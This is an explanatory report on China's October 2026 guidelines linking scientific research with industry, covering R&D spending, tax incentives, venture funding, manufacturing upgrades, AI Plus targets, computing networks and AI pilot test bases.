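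The text is more specific than its predecessors on institutions. In 2024 Xi asked for better ways to train and use talent. Under measure 19, employers should not base pay or job titles only on the honours a researcher holds, and measure 3 calls for new pay systems at universities and research institutes. Xi also wanted the market and the government to work together. Measure 15 partly applies this by having regulators make fewer on-site inspections and rely more on data. These instructions still contain no numbers, but someone could check in a few years whether they had been carried out.

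One change is in how policy connects research with industry. Chinese officials call the old problem "two skins" (两张皮), meaning that science and the economy exist side by side without connecting. In the People's Daily version of the interview, the NDRC official said that the aim of reform had stayed the same but the route had changed considerably. Earlier policy worked mainly from the supply side, with researchers making a discovery and officials then trying to get it into production and arrange industry around it. The guidelines keep this approach but put more weight on demand, arranging research around industry's needs. Measure 14 begins by calling for research tasks to be set within major national engineering projects, as those projects require them.

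Suppose a railway tunnel needs a boring machine with a bearing that no Chinese company makes well. Under the older approach, a laboratory might develop a better bearing and then look for a buyer. Under measure 14, the tunnel project would commission the bearing, so it would have a buyer from the start who could test it in use. That should prevent some wasted work on inventions that nobody wants. Commissioning works less well for research whose users don't exist yet, which may be why measure 1 also protects basic research that scientists choose for themselves. A guaranteed state customer can also keep a poor supplier in business, especially if the project managers aren't free to reject the bearing.

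The closing part gives institutions duties that were not in Xi's speech. The Office belongs to the Party commission through which Xi oversees economic policy, and the NDRC has the staff and the contacts with provincial planners. Together they can settle disputes between ministries that neither could easily settle alone. Theoretical research comes first on their list, ahead of planning and monitoring, so the leadership evidently does not regard the theory as finished.

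Xi had already warned against rushes and bubbles in March 2024, but he stated no consequence for anyone who ignored him. The guidelines add one by making officials answerable for major losses, though they don't specify how large a loss has to be or who decides. They also leave out Xi's call to tolerate failure. That call was about innovators and the threat is to officials, so the two don't formally conflict, but an official who has to approve an innovator's subsidy may find them harder to reconcile.

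The October guidelines also omit "self-reliance and strength in science and technology" (科技自立自强), a standard phrase that appears in Xi's speech and in the title of Part 3 of the plan. The leadership still seems to hold this aim. Measure 2 is about key core technologies, and the NDRC official used the phrase in the commentary, arguing that China must pursue self-reliance under more open conditions. The drafters may have wanted a less defensive tone, or may have thought the plan had covered the point.

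### Why October 2026?

The NDRC official gave three reasons for issuing the guidelines: Xi's statements, the five-year plan that began in 2026 and problems in the provinces. In Xinhua's version of the interview, those problems included the neglect of traditional industries and near-identical local plans for new ones.

Xi's statements explain why a document should exist, but they could have justified one in 2024 or 2025 just as well. The plan better explains why the guidelines came out in 2026, though not why in October, since the legislature had approved the plan in March and a document meant only to launch it could have come out then. By October, provinces and ministries were carrying out the plan, and guidance could still influence which projects they chose.

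The problems in the provinces explain most about the guidelines' contents. The official said that all four principles were corrections to mistakes already made. The Chinese word for these problems, 苗头性, means that they are just beginning to show, but Xi had described much the same behaviour to the Jiangsu delegation in March 2024 and to business people two months later. His warnings apparently didn't work, since the leadership repeated them in a joint document of the Central Committee and the State Council, this time with a threat.

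### Since publication

The main instructions on what should happen next came with the guidelines. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's account of the interview, the NDRC official told regions and ministries to combine the work with three things already under way: a Party study campaign on how officials should judge their own achievements, the five-year plan and the specialised plans under it, and the reforms that the Third Plenum ordered in 2024. As part of the study campaign, officials are to "strictly" correct headlong rushes and copycat industrial projects.

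The official was therefore relying on existing channels, which makes the guidelines' effects hard to trace. Two months after publication, it is difficult to identify a provincial or ministry plan written specifically to carry them out. Some may well exist, and others may appear under different names, such as a province's robotics plan or a ministry's new rule on research pay. The guidelines set no deadline for producing such plans.

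The next chances to check are the leadership's economic conference, normally held in December, and the NDRC's next annual report to the legislature, due in March. By then it should be clear whether the larger tax deduction for small technology companies in measure 4 has a percentage, and whether the NDRC has begun to publish anything from the monitoring it must now do.

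## How are breakthroughs in core technologies supposed to happen?

The October guidelines set out a route from basic research to a product that somebody buys. The NDRC official told Beijing News that measures 1 to 5 cover first what to do, then who does it, and then what counts as success. Four later measures support this route. Measure 14 changes the rules for state research projects and inventions, measure 16 is about finance, and measures 18 and 19 are about people.

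The five-year plan already contained most of these instruments. On 21 October, the General Offices of the Central Committee and the State Council followed the guidelines with *关于推动科技创新和产业创新深度融合的意见* (2026), or "Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological and Industrial Innovation". The Opinions often explain how an instrument should work where the guidelines only name it.

### Basic research and core technologies

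The official said Measure 1, on original and disruptive innovation, is for the long term because international competition is moving towards basic science. Measure 2, on key core technologies, is for now, the official said, because China cannot get such technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

Breakthroughs in core technologies can depend on scientific research. Suppose a Chinese company wants to make the electronic controller that guides a high-precision machine tool. It can copy the functions of a foreign controller fairly quickly, but to match that controller's accuracy, it may need research on how the tool and the metal deform as they heat up. Measure 1 calls for organised research on such gaps in technical and engineering science, and also supports scientists who choose their own questions.

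EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the plan, has more on how the state should choose which basic research to fund. Under the plan, the state would find new ways to select and fund "non-consensus" projects, on which expert reviewers disagree. When a panel averages its reviewers' scores, a proposal that all of them find decent will usually rank above one that half find brilliant and half find absurd. The plan would also give original and disruptive projects a larger share of major national programmes, and give leading teams and young researchers longer, steadier funding.

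### What China spends on research

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, 8.2% more than in 2024, according to 国家统计局's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the official statistical bulletin. That was 2.80% of GDP. The share passed the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time and ranked 12th in the world, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

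| Type of research | Spending in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, with no particular use in view | 283.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Applied research, towards a practical goal | 444.2 | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Experimental development of products and processes | 3,201.2 | 81.5% | 8.4% |

Spending on basic research is growing fastest. Basic research made up only 4.8% of R&D spending in 2012, according to 新民周刊 (2025), a Shanghai news magazine. Its share has risen since then but is still about half the American share of around 15%. Applied research deserves more attention than it gets. It includes much of the work between a discovery and a product, where Chinese officials say the system works badly, and spending on it grew more slowly than spending on basic research or experimental development.

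Companies did 77.4% of the spending, government research institutes 11.6% and universities 8.7%. Companies everywhere put most of their research money into products, so raising basic research's share substantially would probably take more public money or stronger tax incentives. But government spending on science and technology rose only 4.4% in 2025, to 1.32 trillion yuan, and local governments paid about two-thirds of it.

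The plan targets growth in total research spending of more than 7% a year after inflation until 2030. It labels this target "anticipatory", meaning the government hopes to meet it but isn't bound to. The target isn't very demanding, since the plan puts growth in 2025 at 9.1% on the same basis. The statistical bulletin gives 8.2% for that year because it doesn't adjust for falling prices. Growth of 7% a year would take spending to about 5.5 trillion yuan in 2025 prices by 2030, or roughly 3.1% of GDP if the economy grew by 4.5% to 5% a year. The plan also promises a "marked increase" in the share spent on basic research but sets no number.

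Times Higher Education's *China hikes research spending as self-reliance remains priority* (2026) reported that some outside academics see economic development becoming "subservient" to technological progress. The October guidelines describe the reverse, with technology serving productivity. But research spending is much easier to raise than productivity, and the plan sets a fixed figure only for research spending. Labour productivity is to grow faster than GDP, and total factor productivity is to "rise steadily".

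### The new-type whole-nation system

Measure 2 relies on what the Party calls the new-type whole-nation system (新型举国体制) for breakthroughs in core technologies. The state chooses a technological goal, then directs laboratories, universities, companies and money towards it. The older version produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite in the 1960s and early 1970s, when the state owned every organisation involved and was the only customer. "New-type" means that companies, including private ones, now do much of the work and the results are supposed to sell.

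The case for this system is clearest for products with many parts. A machine-tool controller needs chips, sensors, motors and software, and one bad component can spoil the whole machine. If a ministry funds a separate project for each, it may get four good components that don't work together. Each supplier also has little reason to improve its part until the others improve theirs. Measure 2 therefore calls for work on the whole chain at once, along with the money, skills and suppliers it needs.

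The plan and the follow-up Opinions describe several ways to organise such work:

- In "open competition" (揭榜挂帅), the authorities publish a problem and let any capable team bid to solve it, whatever the team's rank or history.
- In "race-track" selection, several teams work on the same problem, and the authorities drop the weaker ones as results come in.
- Under milestone funding, a team gets each payment only after it reaches an agreed stage.
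- With prizes and after-the-fact subsidies, the state pays once something works.

These methods address a weakness of central mobilisation: planners can choose the wrong technical approach and commit everyone to it. Running three teams in parallel is wasteful if the best design is obvious, but it is an inexpensive way to guard against a bad choice if nobody knows which design will work. Prizes shift the risk from the state to the team, so they suit companies that can absorb the loss if they fail, and may keep out small ones that can't.

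### Who does the work

The official divided responsibility for breakthroughs ("who does it") between government and market. Measure 3 covers the government's side, which it calls "national strategic science and technology forces": national laboratories, state research institutes, leading research universities and large technology companies.

National laboratories are at the top and are to organise major national projects, build shared research platforms and try out institutional reforms before other bodies do. The national key laboratories below them are smaller and more specialised. 新民周刊 reported in March 2025 that the national laboratories were operating and that the authorities had finished reorganising the key laboratories, more than 250 of which were publicly known. The plan calls for the two to form one "mission-driven" system. That should reduce duplication, but laboratories that exist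 to carry out assigned missions have less time to notice anything outside them.

Measure 4 covers the market's side and gives companies new ways to take part in state research. A company can start a project with its own money and, if the work meets a national strategic need, apply for the state to adopt it as a national project. Tian Yun, a Beijing economist, told Tao and Ma that coordination between government and market could help identify innovative projects in different regions and parts of industry. A company's willingness to spend its own money is useful evidence because it suggests that someone close to the market expects the project to work. But the state may end up paying for research that the company would have done anyway.

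The guidelines also support capable private companies in leading major national research tasks. Leading a task is worth more than taking part in it because, under the plan, the lead company gets more freedom to choose the technical approach, pick its partners and divide the money. The follow-up Opinions add that companies should, in principle, lead national projects with a clear industrial use. The Opinions would also put more company experts and venture investors on the panels that write project calls, choose winners and check results. On a trial basis, they would open more of the National Natural Science Foundation's funding to private companies.

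These changes reflect the fact that companies already account for more than three-quarters of China's research spending. They also create a conflict of interest, because the companies that advise on what the state should fund will often be the ones that apply for the funding. Neither the guidelines nor the follow-up Opinions explain how panels should handle this.

### The corporate research reserve

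Companies often cut their research budgets first in a bad year. The guidelines' remedy is a corporate research reserve (研发准备金), money that a company sets aside in advance, accounts for separately and can spend only on research.

The guidelines don't describe how a reserve should work, but some provinces already have rules. The Fujian Science and Technology Department's trial rules, *福建省企业研发准备金制度实施工作指引（试行）* (2026), require a company to decide where the money comes from, how much to set aside and when, and how it can spend the money. The board or an equivalent body approves these internal rules, and the company registers them with the province. Companies that lead provincial research projects approved from 2026 must have a reserve for each project, but for most others it is voluntary.

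The reserve contains no public money, but Fujian gives companies that register one better access to public funding. They get priority when officials recommend candidates for research programmes and awards, and from 2027 to 2029 they get extra points when they bid to lead provincial projects. A company can claim the research tax deduction only when it spends the money, not when it sets it aside. A company could therefore register a reserve mainly for the points. Fujian's science officials plan to check how companies use the funds, but only through occasional visits.

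The reserve could matter more in state-owned companies. The state holds their managers accountable for maintaining or increasing the value of its assets, and a failed research project looks like a loss of assets. The follow-up Opinions encourage state companies to exclude their reserves from that assessment and to tolerate errors in spending them. A company that spends 100 million yuan on research with a university also lowers its profit by that amount, but its assessors can add some of the money back when they judge the managers. The Opinions, as Xinhua reported them, call for a larger add-back for such joint research, again without giving a percentage.

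### The extra tax deduction

Companies can normally deduct research costs from their taxable profit, as they do wages or rent. China also lets them deduct an extra amount on top of what they spent, currently 100% of research costs for most eligible companies.

A profitable company that spends 100 million yuan on research deducts that amount as an ordinary cost, then deducts another 100 million under the research policy. At the standard corporate tax rate of 25%, the second deduction saves it 25 million yuan. Certified high-technology companies pay 15%, so the same deduction saves them only 15 million.

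| Extra deduction on 100 million yuan of research | Saving at 25% tax | Saving at 15% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the general rate | 25 million yuan | 15 million yuan |
| 120%, for qualifying chip and machine-tool companies | 30 million yuan | 18 million yuan |

The 120% rate runs from 2023 to the end of 2027, under the finance ministry and three other agencies' *关于提高集成电路和工业母机企业研发费用加计扣除比例的公告* (2023).

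The higher deduction that measure 4 promises small technology companies still has no rate. The plan made the same promise in March, and the follow-up Opinions repeated it twelve days after the guidelines, again without a number. Several experts interviewed in Yicai's *中央明确！提高这些企业研发费用加计扣除比例* (2026) expected 120% or a little more. Earlier increases also started with small technology companies, which got a 75% deduction in 2017 and a 100% deduction in 2022, both times before companies in general.

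Raising the deduction from 100% to 120% would save a company only 5 million yuan on 100 million yuan of research at the standard tax rate, and 3 million at the reduced one. A company with no taxable profit would save nothing that year. As Xinhua explained, a loss-making company can still claim the deduction, which increases the losses it can set against later profits, but this helps only if the company survives long enough to make a profit. Tian Binbin, a tax scholar, told Yicai that many young technology companies are in this position, and suggested giving them more years to use their losses.

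The deduction's great advantage is that officials don't have to choose which companies or projects to support. Any company outside a list of excluded industries can claim it, even without a high-technology certificate and even if the research fails. The deduction and related policies on company innovation and technology transfer saved companies 659.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about half of what all levels of government spent on science and technology in the whole of 2025.

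But companies can relabel ordinary costs as research. Yicai describes a medical technology company in Tibet that passed off technology it had bought as research it had commissioned, and underpaid its tax by about 10 million yuan over four years. Tian Zhiwei, of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, expects each further increase in the deduction to achieve less. He would prefer a credit for spending above a company's three-year average, which would reward only additional research.

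*研发费用加计扣除政策与数字企业创新* (Xiang Qingyu, 2026) reports more encouraging results for digital companies. Research that benefited from the deduction produced more innovation at the margin, and the effect was stronger for high-quality innovation. However, the study covered only listed companies, so its findings may not apply to the small companies that measure 4 is meant to help.

### From the laboratory to a customer

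The last of the official's three questions was what counts as success. Under measure 5, research succeeds when it ends up in production, and several instruments address the different reasons it often doesn't.

The first buyer of a new machine takes a risk that later buyers don't. If a steelmaker installs an untried Chinese controller and it fails, the lost production may cost far more than the steelmaker saved on the price. So it buys a foreign one, and the Chinese supplier never gets the experience it needs to improve. Measure 2 calls for officials to carry out existing policies on the "first unit" of new equipment and the "first batch" of new materials. Since 2015 these have included subsidised insurance, which compensates buyers if the new product fails. The subsidy makes most sense for the first few sales, because customers probably have a good reason to avoid a product that still needs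 it after a hundred.

Small companies face a similar problem with university research. A valve maker might want to use a university's new coating but hesitate to pay a large fee before it knows whether the coating works on valves. Under "use first, pay later" (先使用后付费), it gets the licence, tries the coating in production and pays afterwards. The university bears the risk, but it gives up little if the patent would otherwise have sat unused. It also needs a way to check what the valve maker earned, since the valve maker has a reason to understate it.

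University managers may also be afraid to sell patents. Inventions that researchers make as part of their jobs can count as state property. If a university sells a patent for 1 million yuan and the buyer makes 100 million from it, someone may accuse the manager of giving away state assets, so it is safer not to sell. Measure 14 would deepen reforms that give inventors rights over such inventions and exempt them from the ordinary management of state assets. The follow-up Opinions also call for protecting people who did their duty from liability, and raise the possibility of listing conduct that would not be protected.

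Measures 4 and 5 change how the state judges a project. Officials are to plan research and commercial use together at the start, let users evaluate the results, and check actual use at the end. The follow-up Opinions make it a rule that technology is tested through application and products through the market. For the machine-tool controller, a factory's record of accuracy and breakdowns would count for more than a prototype and patents.

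This is a better test for most applied projects, but it is harder to run. It may take years to know whether a controller works well, long after the research budget has closed, and a good one may sell badly because a foreign rival cut prices. Using the same test for basic research would be a mistake, and the plan doesn't do so. It has other scientists judge basic research on its originality, and users and the market judge applied work.

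### Patient capital

Even a good controller may take ten years to earn back its costs, so a bank loan due in three years doesn't help. Measure 16 is meant to expand "patient capital", which is investment that can go many years without a return. It would support long-term investors who put money into young, small companies working on "hard technology", such as chips or new materials, rather than consumer apps.

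State investors are a large source of such money, but their own rules discourage patience. Imagine a state venture fund that backs ten start-ups. Seven fail within four years, two return roughly what the fund invested, and one pays for all the others in year nine. An auditor who checks each investment every year will find seven failures before the success, so the fund's managers will prefer safer companies. The follow-up Opinions therefore call for assessment over long periods, different supervision for different kinds of fund, and better ways for funds to sell their stakes. Measure 16 also supports stock-market listings and mergers, which let investors get their money out. Local government funds, which have had problems of their own, will also have to follow these rules if they are to invest for the long term.

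Some of the money is already available. In January 2026 Yin Hejun, the science minister, said that a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund had started operating and that a central-bank lending programme for innovation and equipment upgrades had grown to 800 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *Continue to improve the implementation mechanism of tax incentives for technology innovation* (2026). Only the fund is patient capital in the strict sense. The programme gives banks cheap money to lend to companies, which must repay the loans whether or not the technology works. Such loans suit a factory buying new machines better than a laboratory start-up with no sales.

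Banks also struggle to judge companies with few buildings or machines to offer as security. The follow-up Opinions promote an "innovation points" system, which scores small technology companies on their capacity to innovate. Loan officers can then consider more than property, but companies also have a reason to inflate their scores, as they do with the research spending they report for the research deduction.

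### Training and judging researchers

The guidelines treat the supply of skilled people as part of the same chain. Under Measure 18, universities would adjust their subjects as technology and industry change, and the plan singles out artificial intelligence and integrated circuits for early planning. It also promises more student places to institutions that take on major research tasks. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, the plan's last year, so for now people who have already trained will do most of the work.

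That makes movement between jobs more urgent. In the People's Daily interview, the NDRC official listed it as a priority alongside training and better incentives. An academic who knows how to fix a company's controller may not want to leave a secure university post to do it. The follow-up Opinions support secondments, part-time company jobs and leave to start a business, and propose that more students have both an academic and an industrial supervisor.

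The change to how researchers are evaluated is cautious. Measure 19 calls for a "moderate" decoupling of rewards from papers, projects and prizes, so all three will still count. Under the follow-up Opinions, universities, institutes and individual researchers are also evaluated on cooperation with industry and success in turning research into products. This should help an engineer who spent three years solving a factory's problem and published nothing. But a university can count contracts as mechanically as it once counted papers, and a physicist whose work has no buyer could do worse than under the old system.

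### When state mobilisation has worked

China's high-speed trains are a well-documented success. From 2004 the railway ministry invited foreign manufacturers to supply trains on condition that they worked with Chinese partners and transferred technology. It channelled negotiations through a few Chinese buyers, so the foreign companies had to compete for access to a huge market. China opened its first 350 km/h line in 2008 and by 2017 was running the Fuxing, a train developed to its own standards. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (2019) put construction costs at about two-thirds of those in other countries and estimated an economic return of 8% on the network as it stood in 2015. But the rapid development also compromised safety. Forty people died in a collision near Wenzhou in 2011, and the official investigation found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment.

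Lu Feng, a political scientist at Peking University, argued in *冲破迷雾* (2019) that buying foreign designs doesn't explain this success. In Lu's account, Chinese train makers could learn from those designs because they had spent decades developing their own trains, and the state's decision to build a large dedicated network gave them enough orders to keep improving.

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) lacked both experience and customer orders. It started in 2017 with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan in making advanced chips, and it hired a former research chief of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, to run it. Its majority owner had no record in the industry and did not pay in its promised capital, while a local government investor did. By early 2020 HSMC had pledged a newly imported chipmaking machine to a bank for a loan. That July the district government disclosed a large funding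 gap. In early 2021, having never made a commercial chip, the company told its remaining staff to leave.

HSMC was a local venture that took advantage of a national priority, so its collapse is better evidence about how funding applicants are vetted than about centrally run programmes. Milestone payments and panels with real industry experts would probably have exposed it sooner. They would help less when an honest project hits a hard technical problem, which is more common in core technologies.

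*Technology Policy and Global Warming* (2010), by David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, argues that the American atomic bomb and Moon programmes were poor models for clean energy, because the government was the customer for both and cost mattered much less than performance. Clean energy technology has to suit many private buyers who care about price. By that argument, the whole-nation system should do best with products such as trains, satellites and power grids, where the state or its companies place the orders, and worse with machine tools and most chips. Foreign train makers also agreed to share their designs, whereas the guidelines mostly concern technologies that foreign suppliers might withhold. Until those suppliers stop selling, a Chinese factory owner who needs a controller can still buy the better one from abroad.

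## What do the guidelines ask of manufacturing and artificial intelligence?

Measures 6 to 10 of the October guidelines are about putting new controllers, robots and AI models to work, since they raise productivity only when they are used. Measures 6 to 8 each deal with one class of industry, while measures 9 and 10, on digital technology and AI, apply to all three classes.

| Class | Sectors named | Main instruments |
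|---|---|---|
| Traditional (measure 6) | Mining, metallurgy, chemicals, light industry, textiles, machinery, shipbuilding, construction; also farming and services | Higher national standards, new equipment, tax relief for upgrades |
| Emerging (measure 7) | New-generation information technology, new energy, new materials, connected new-energy vehicles, robots, biomedicine, high-end equipment, aerospace | Regional clusters, specialisation, cooperation between regions |
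| Future (measure 8) | Quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence, sixth-generation mobile networks | Trials of different technologies and business models, shared investment risk |

The classes overlap. A humanoid robot fits "robots" in measure 7, "embodied intelligence" in measure 8 and the "smart terminals" that measure 10 would bring into wider use. Of the three class measures, only measure 8 includes a promise to share investment risk, so a company that makes ordinary factory robots has a reason to present them as a technology covered by measure 8.

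### Upgrading traditional industries

Measure 6, the longest of the 19, aims to strengthen the eight industrial sectors' position in the global division of labour. Its first instrument is national standards. If the government raises the minimum efficiency of electric motors, for example, every company whose motors fall short has to redesign them or stop selling them. Officials don't have to pick which companies deserve help, but a small workshop may find the redesign much harder to afford than a large one.

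The state would therefore pay part of the cost, through tax relief, funding for technical upgrades and a large-scale programme to replace old equipment. The new machines would often come from the emerging industries, so measure 6 creates some of the demand that measure 7 depends on. The guidelines also encourage "service-oriented manufacturing". A compressor maker, for example, might keep ownership of its machines and charge customers for compressed air, which gives it a reason to build machines that rarely break down.

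The Party's October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs in *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, list the same eight sectors in the same order. They also call for keeping manufacturing at a "reasonable proportion" of the economy, which is harder to check than the previous five-year plan's goal of keeping the proportion "basically stable".

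### Why the new comes first

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) translates the guidelines' fourth principle as "establishing the new before abolishing the old". Suppose a city has a steelworks with 8,000 employees and wants to become a centre for batteries. If the mayor closes the steelworks first, to free land and bank credit, the city immediately loses wages, tax revenue and its repair shops' main customer, and the battery factory may open three years late or never. Under the principle, the steelworks stays open and modernises until the new industry can sustain itself.

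The closing part of the guidelines supports this by forbidding "industrial hollowing-out" and breaks in the industrial chain. The argument about jobs comes from the NDRC official, since the guidelines don't mention employment.

The protection is also temporary. According to Beijing News, the official said that whatever ought to go should go "resolutely" once its replacement is in place. The guidelines contain no test for when that is, and they don't require the new jobs to be in the same city or suitable for the same people. A 50-year-old furnace worker is unlikely to get a job designing battery cells. Without a test, a mayor could also keep a hopeless factory open by claiming that the new industry isn't ready, which is a real danger in sectors with excess capacity.

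Modernisation can eliminate jobs even if the factory survives. A mill that installs automatic inspection needs fewer inspectors. The State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 calls for officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs. It also favours using AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. The October guidelines repeat none of this, though they promise lifelong vocational training.

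### Emerging and future industries

Measure 7 would turn some emerging industries into "pillar industries", large enough to support the whole economy. Regions are to build clusters with different strengths and divide up the work within a single product. One province might make motors for robots, another the gears and a third the software, instead of all three building complete robots and undercutting each other. Eastern provinces are to help central, western and north-eastern ones develop suitable industries, with companies leading the cooperation. Dividing the work this way is sensible in principle, but a province that makes gears gets less prestige, and possibly less tax revenue, than one that makes the finished robot.

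Measure 7 also covers commercial space flight and the "low-altitude economy", which Reuters describes as businesses based on civilian drones, air taxis and small aircraft. The guidelines allow both to develop only "on the premise of ensuring safety". They set that condition for no other industry in measures 6 to 8, probably because a falling drone is an obvious danger to bystanders.

In future industries, by contrast, nobody knows which technology will succeed. Quantum computers, for instance, can store information in superconducting circuits, trapped ions or particles of light. Measure 8 therefore calls for exploring several technical routes, along with typical uses, business models and regulatory rules. The rules matter because a company with a working brain implant can't sell it until a regulator decides what safety evidence to require and who pays if the implant fails.

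### How fast high-tech manufacturing is growing

Official statistics don't use the guidelines' three classes. The closest categories are high-tech manufacturing (including medicines, electronics and aircraft) and equipment manufacturing (including machinery, vehicles and electronics). The two overlap, so their growth rates shouldn't be added.

| Growth from a year earlier | August 2026 | October 2026 | January–October 2026 |
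|---|---|---|---|
| All industry | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| High-tech manufacturing | 16.7% | 17.6% | |
| Equipment manufacturing | | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Industrial robots produced | 34.6% | 26% | 32.3% |

The August figures come from Tao and Ma, the October figures from Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026), and the ten-month figures for equipment and robots from Wang's *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026). The figures for industry, high-tech and equipment measure value added at companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan.

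Equipment manufacturing contributed 3.7 percentage points of the 5.3% growth in industrial output over the ten months. The rest of industry, nearly two-thirds of the total, contributed the other 1.6 points and grew by only about 2.5%. Mining grew by 0.7% in October. The traditional sectors that measure 6 would strengthen are growing slowly, though some companies in them may be doing well.

Wang reports that equipment manufacturing now makes up 37.9% of industrial output, 1.8 points more than a year earlier. Manufacturing as a whole accounts for about a quarter of China's GDP, down from nearly a third in the mid-2000s. So high-tech factories are taking up more of a sector that has been shrinking relative to services.

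The output figures also don't measure demand. A robot counts as output when a factory makes it, whether a Chinese company installs it, a foreign one buys it or it sits in a warehouse. Fu Linghui, a spokesperson for the statistics bureau, told reporters in November that the imbalance between strong supply and weak domestic demand was still pronounced. A survey of factory managers gave a reading of 49.3 for October, where anything below 50 indicates contraction. But industrial profits rose 15.5% over the first nine months, according to Xinhua, so at least some of the extra output was selling at a decent price.

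### Electricity and computing

Measures 11 to 13 are partly about supplying power to these industries. The NDRC official gave energy security as a third reason for the "energy revolution", after industrial competition and the climate: China needs more electricity for its computing network, chips, AI and electric vehicles, and wants more of its energy to come from within the country. The official energy plan for 2026 to 2030 would raise generating capacity from 3.89 billion to 5.4 billion kilowatts (39%) and get half of all electricity from non-fossil sources by 2030. Electricity supply will rise less than capacity, because much of the new capacity will be wind and solar, which don't run all the time. Measure 13 therefore also covers the rules for absorbing and balancing renewable power. In an earlier document on AI and energy, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration asked for computing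 and electricity to expand together.

Measure 9 would complete a national computing network and continue the "East Data, West Compute" project. Data centres in the west can use cheap land and renewable power to do computing work for the crowded east. China Energy News reported in November 2025 that the network has eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters. New large facilities must in principle go into one of those clusters, and the authorities will close or merge small, inefficient ones.

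Distance limits which computing work can be done in the west. Training an AI model on a mill's past records takes hours or weeks, so it hardly matters where the computers are. But a robot arm that has to stop when somebody steps in front of it can't rely on a computer 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal alone takes about 15 milliseconds to get there and back, and a busy network adds more. In China Electronics News, the industry ministry therefore describes a three-layer network of national hubs, regional centres and "edge" computers close to the user.

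The ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026 and gave a figure of 2,185 in August, according to Xinhua. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Capacity is growing rapidly, but the total doesn't measure how much is in use or whether small manufacturers can afford any of it. The ministry has a separate programme to give smaller companies cheap computing, which suggests that many of them can't afford it otherwise.

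### Factory data

AI for industry also needs data that isn't on the internet. A steelmaker's furnace records would help a software company build a better control system, but they also show the steelmaker's costs and mistakes, which its rivals would want to see. The guidelines include rules on data ownership and payment in measure 9 and call for a single national data market in measure 14.

Deciding how much to pay each contributor is the hard part. If 40 mills contribute records and the software company makes a profit, the mill with the strangest faults may have supplied more valuable records than the mill with the most data. The 2025 AI Plus document suggests compensating data owners based on how much value they contribute but gives no formula. A mill that expects little money and some risk will keep its records to itself, even if the market otherwise works well. CCTV's *我国加速推进“人工智能+制造”专项行动*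 (2026) gives a more modest goal of 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027.

### AI Plus and its targets

Measure 10 would "fully implement" AI Plus, a programme more than a year older than the guidelines. Its main text is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The NDRC coordinates the programme.

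The programme's best-known targets concern the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices", such as AI phones and connected cars, and of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The rate should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The State Council didn't explain what the percentages measure. If they mean the share of adults with a reasonably capable smartphone, China may already be close to the targets. If they mean the share of companies that use AI agents for real work, 70% by the end of 2027 is extremely ambitious. The October guidelines don't repeat either figure, so the older document is still the one to check.

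The industry ministry said in August 2026, according to Xinhua, that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI and that China's most advanced smart factories used it in over 70% of their business processes. The second figure covers only a small group of factories, and the first has no stated minimum level of use, so it could include a company whose only AI is a single camera that checks for scratches.

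*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark companies. CCTV reported that by late November 2026 the initiative had produced more than 1,000 uses of AI in 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicines, and that officials had chosen over 100 industrial agents to promote. These figures measure activity, so they don't show how many of the uses saved money.

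### Test bases

Measure 10 calls for national "pilot bases" (中试基地) for AI in particular industries. Pilot testing is the stage between a laboratory and full production. A start-up told Zhejiang's main newspaper that its robot's grip never failed in the laboratory but often missed on a production line. On a real line, the light changes, parts lie at odd angles and other machines get in the way. A base lets such companies find these failures in realistic conditions at low cost.

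China has set up more than 30 national bases. Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026) describes the six in Zhejiang, which do different kinds of work. At the medical base, nearly 300 senior doctors from 64 clinical specialities are designing tests for diagnostic models. A model that spots early stomach cancer in one hospital's scans may do worse with other patients or another make of scanner, and its developer can't easily judge that alone. The culture and tourism base breaks common services, such as digital guides, into modules that small organisations can combine without hiring programmers.

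The petrochemical base in Ningbo tests models in working production environments, where a bad decision could cause a fire or explosion. Its managers told Zhejiang Daily that the models had clearly raised efficiency, though they gave no figures, and that a person still controls the final operation. Human control is a sound precaution as long as the operator has the time and knowledge to question the model's recommendations. An operator who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row may not check the next one carefully.

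Xu and Pan (2026), in *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, found that many existing bases have similar functions, weak management and no clear way to earn money. They trace these faults to poor links with industry. They advise regions with few suitable factories to use a neighbour's base instead of building their own, but local officials hoping for a national title will not welcome that advice.

### One steel mill's results

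The CCTV report on the manufacturing initiative features a steel mill that uses AI to weigh and cut billets, the long bars of semi-finished steel that other machines roll into products. If a billet is too light, the finished product comes out short and may be scrap. If it is too heavy, the mill must trim off steel it has already paid to melt, cast and heat.

Experienced workers used to judge the cut by watching the flame and listening to the furnace. Engineers trained the new system on five years of production records and 2,000 pieces of advice from those workers. The mill now cuts billets to within 0.2% of the target, or four kilograms for a two-tonne billet. CCTV reports total gains of more than 200 million yuan since the system went into use.

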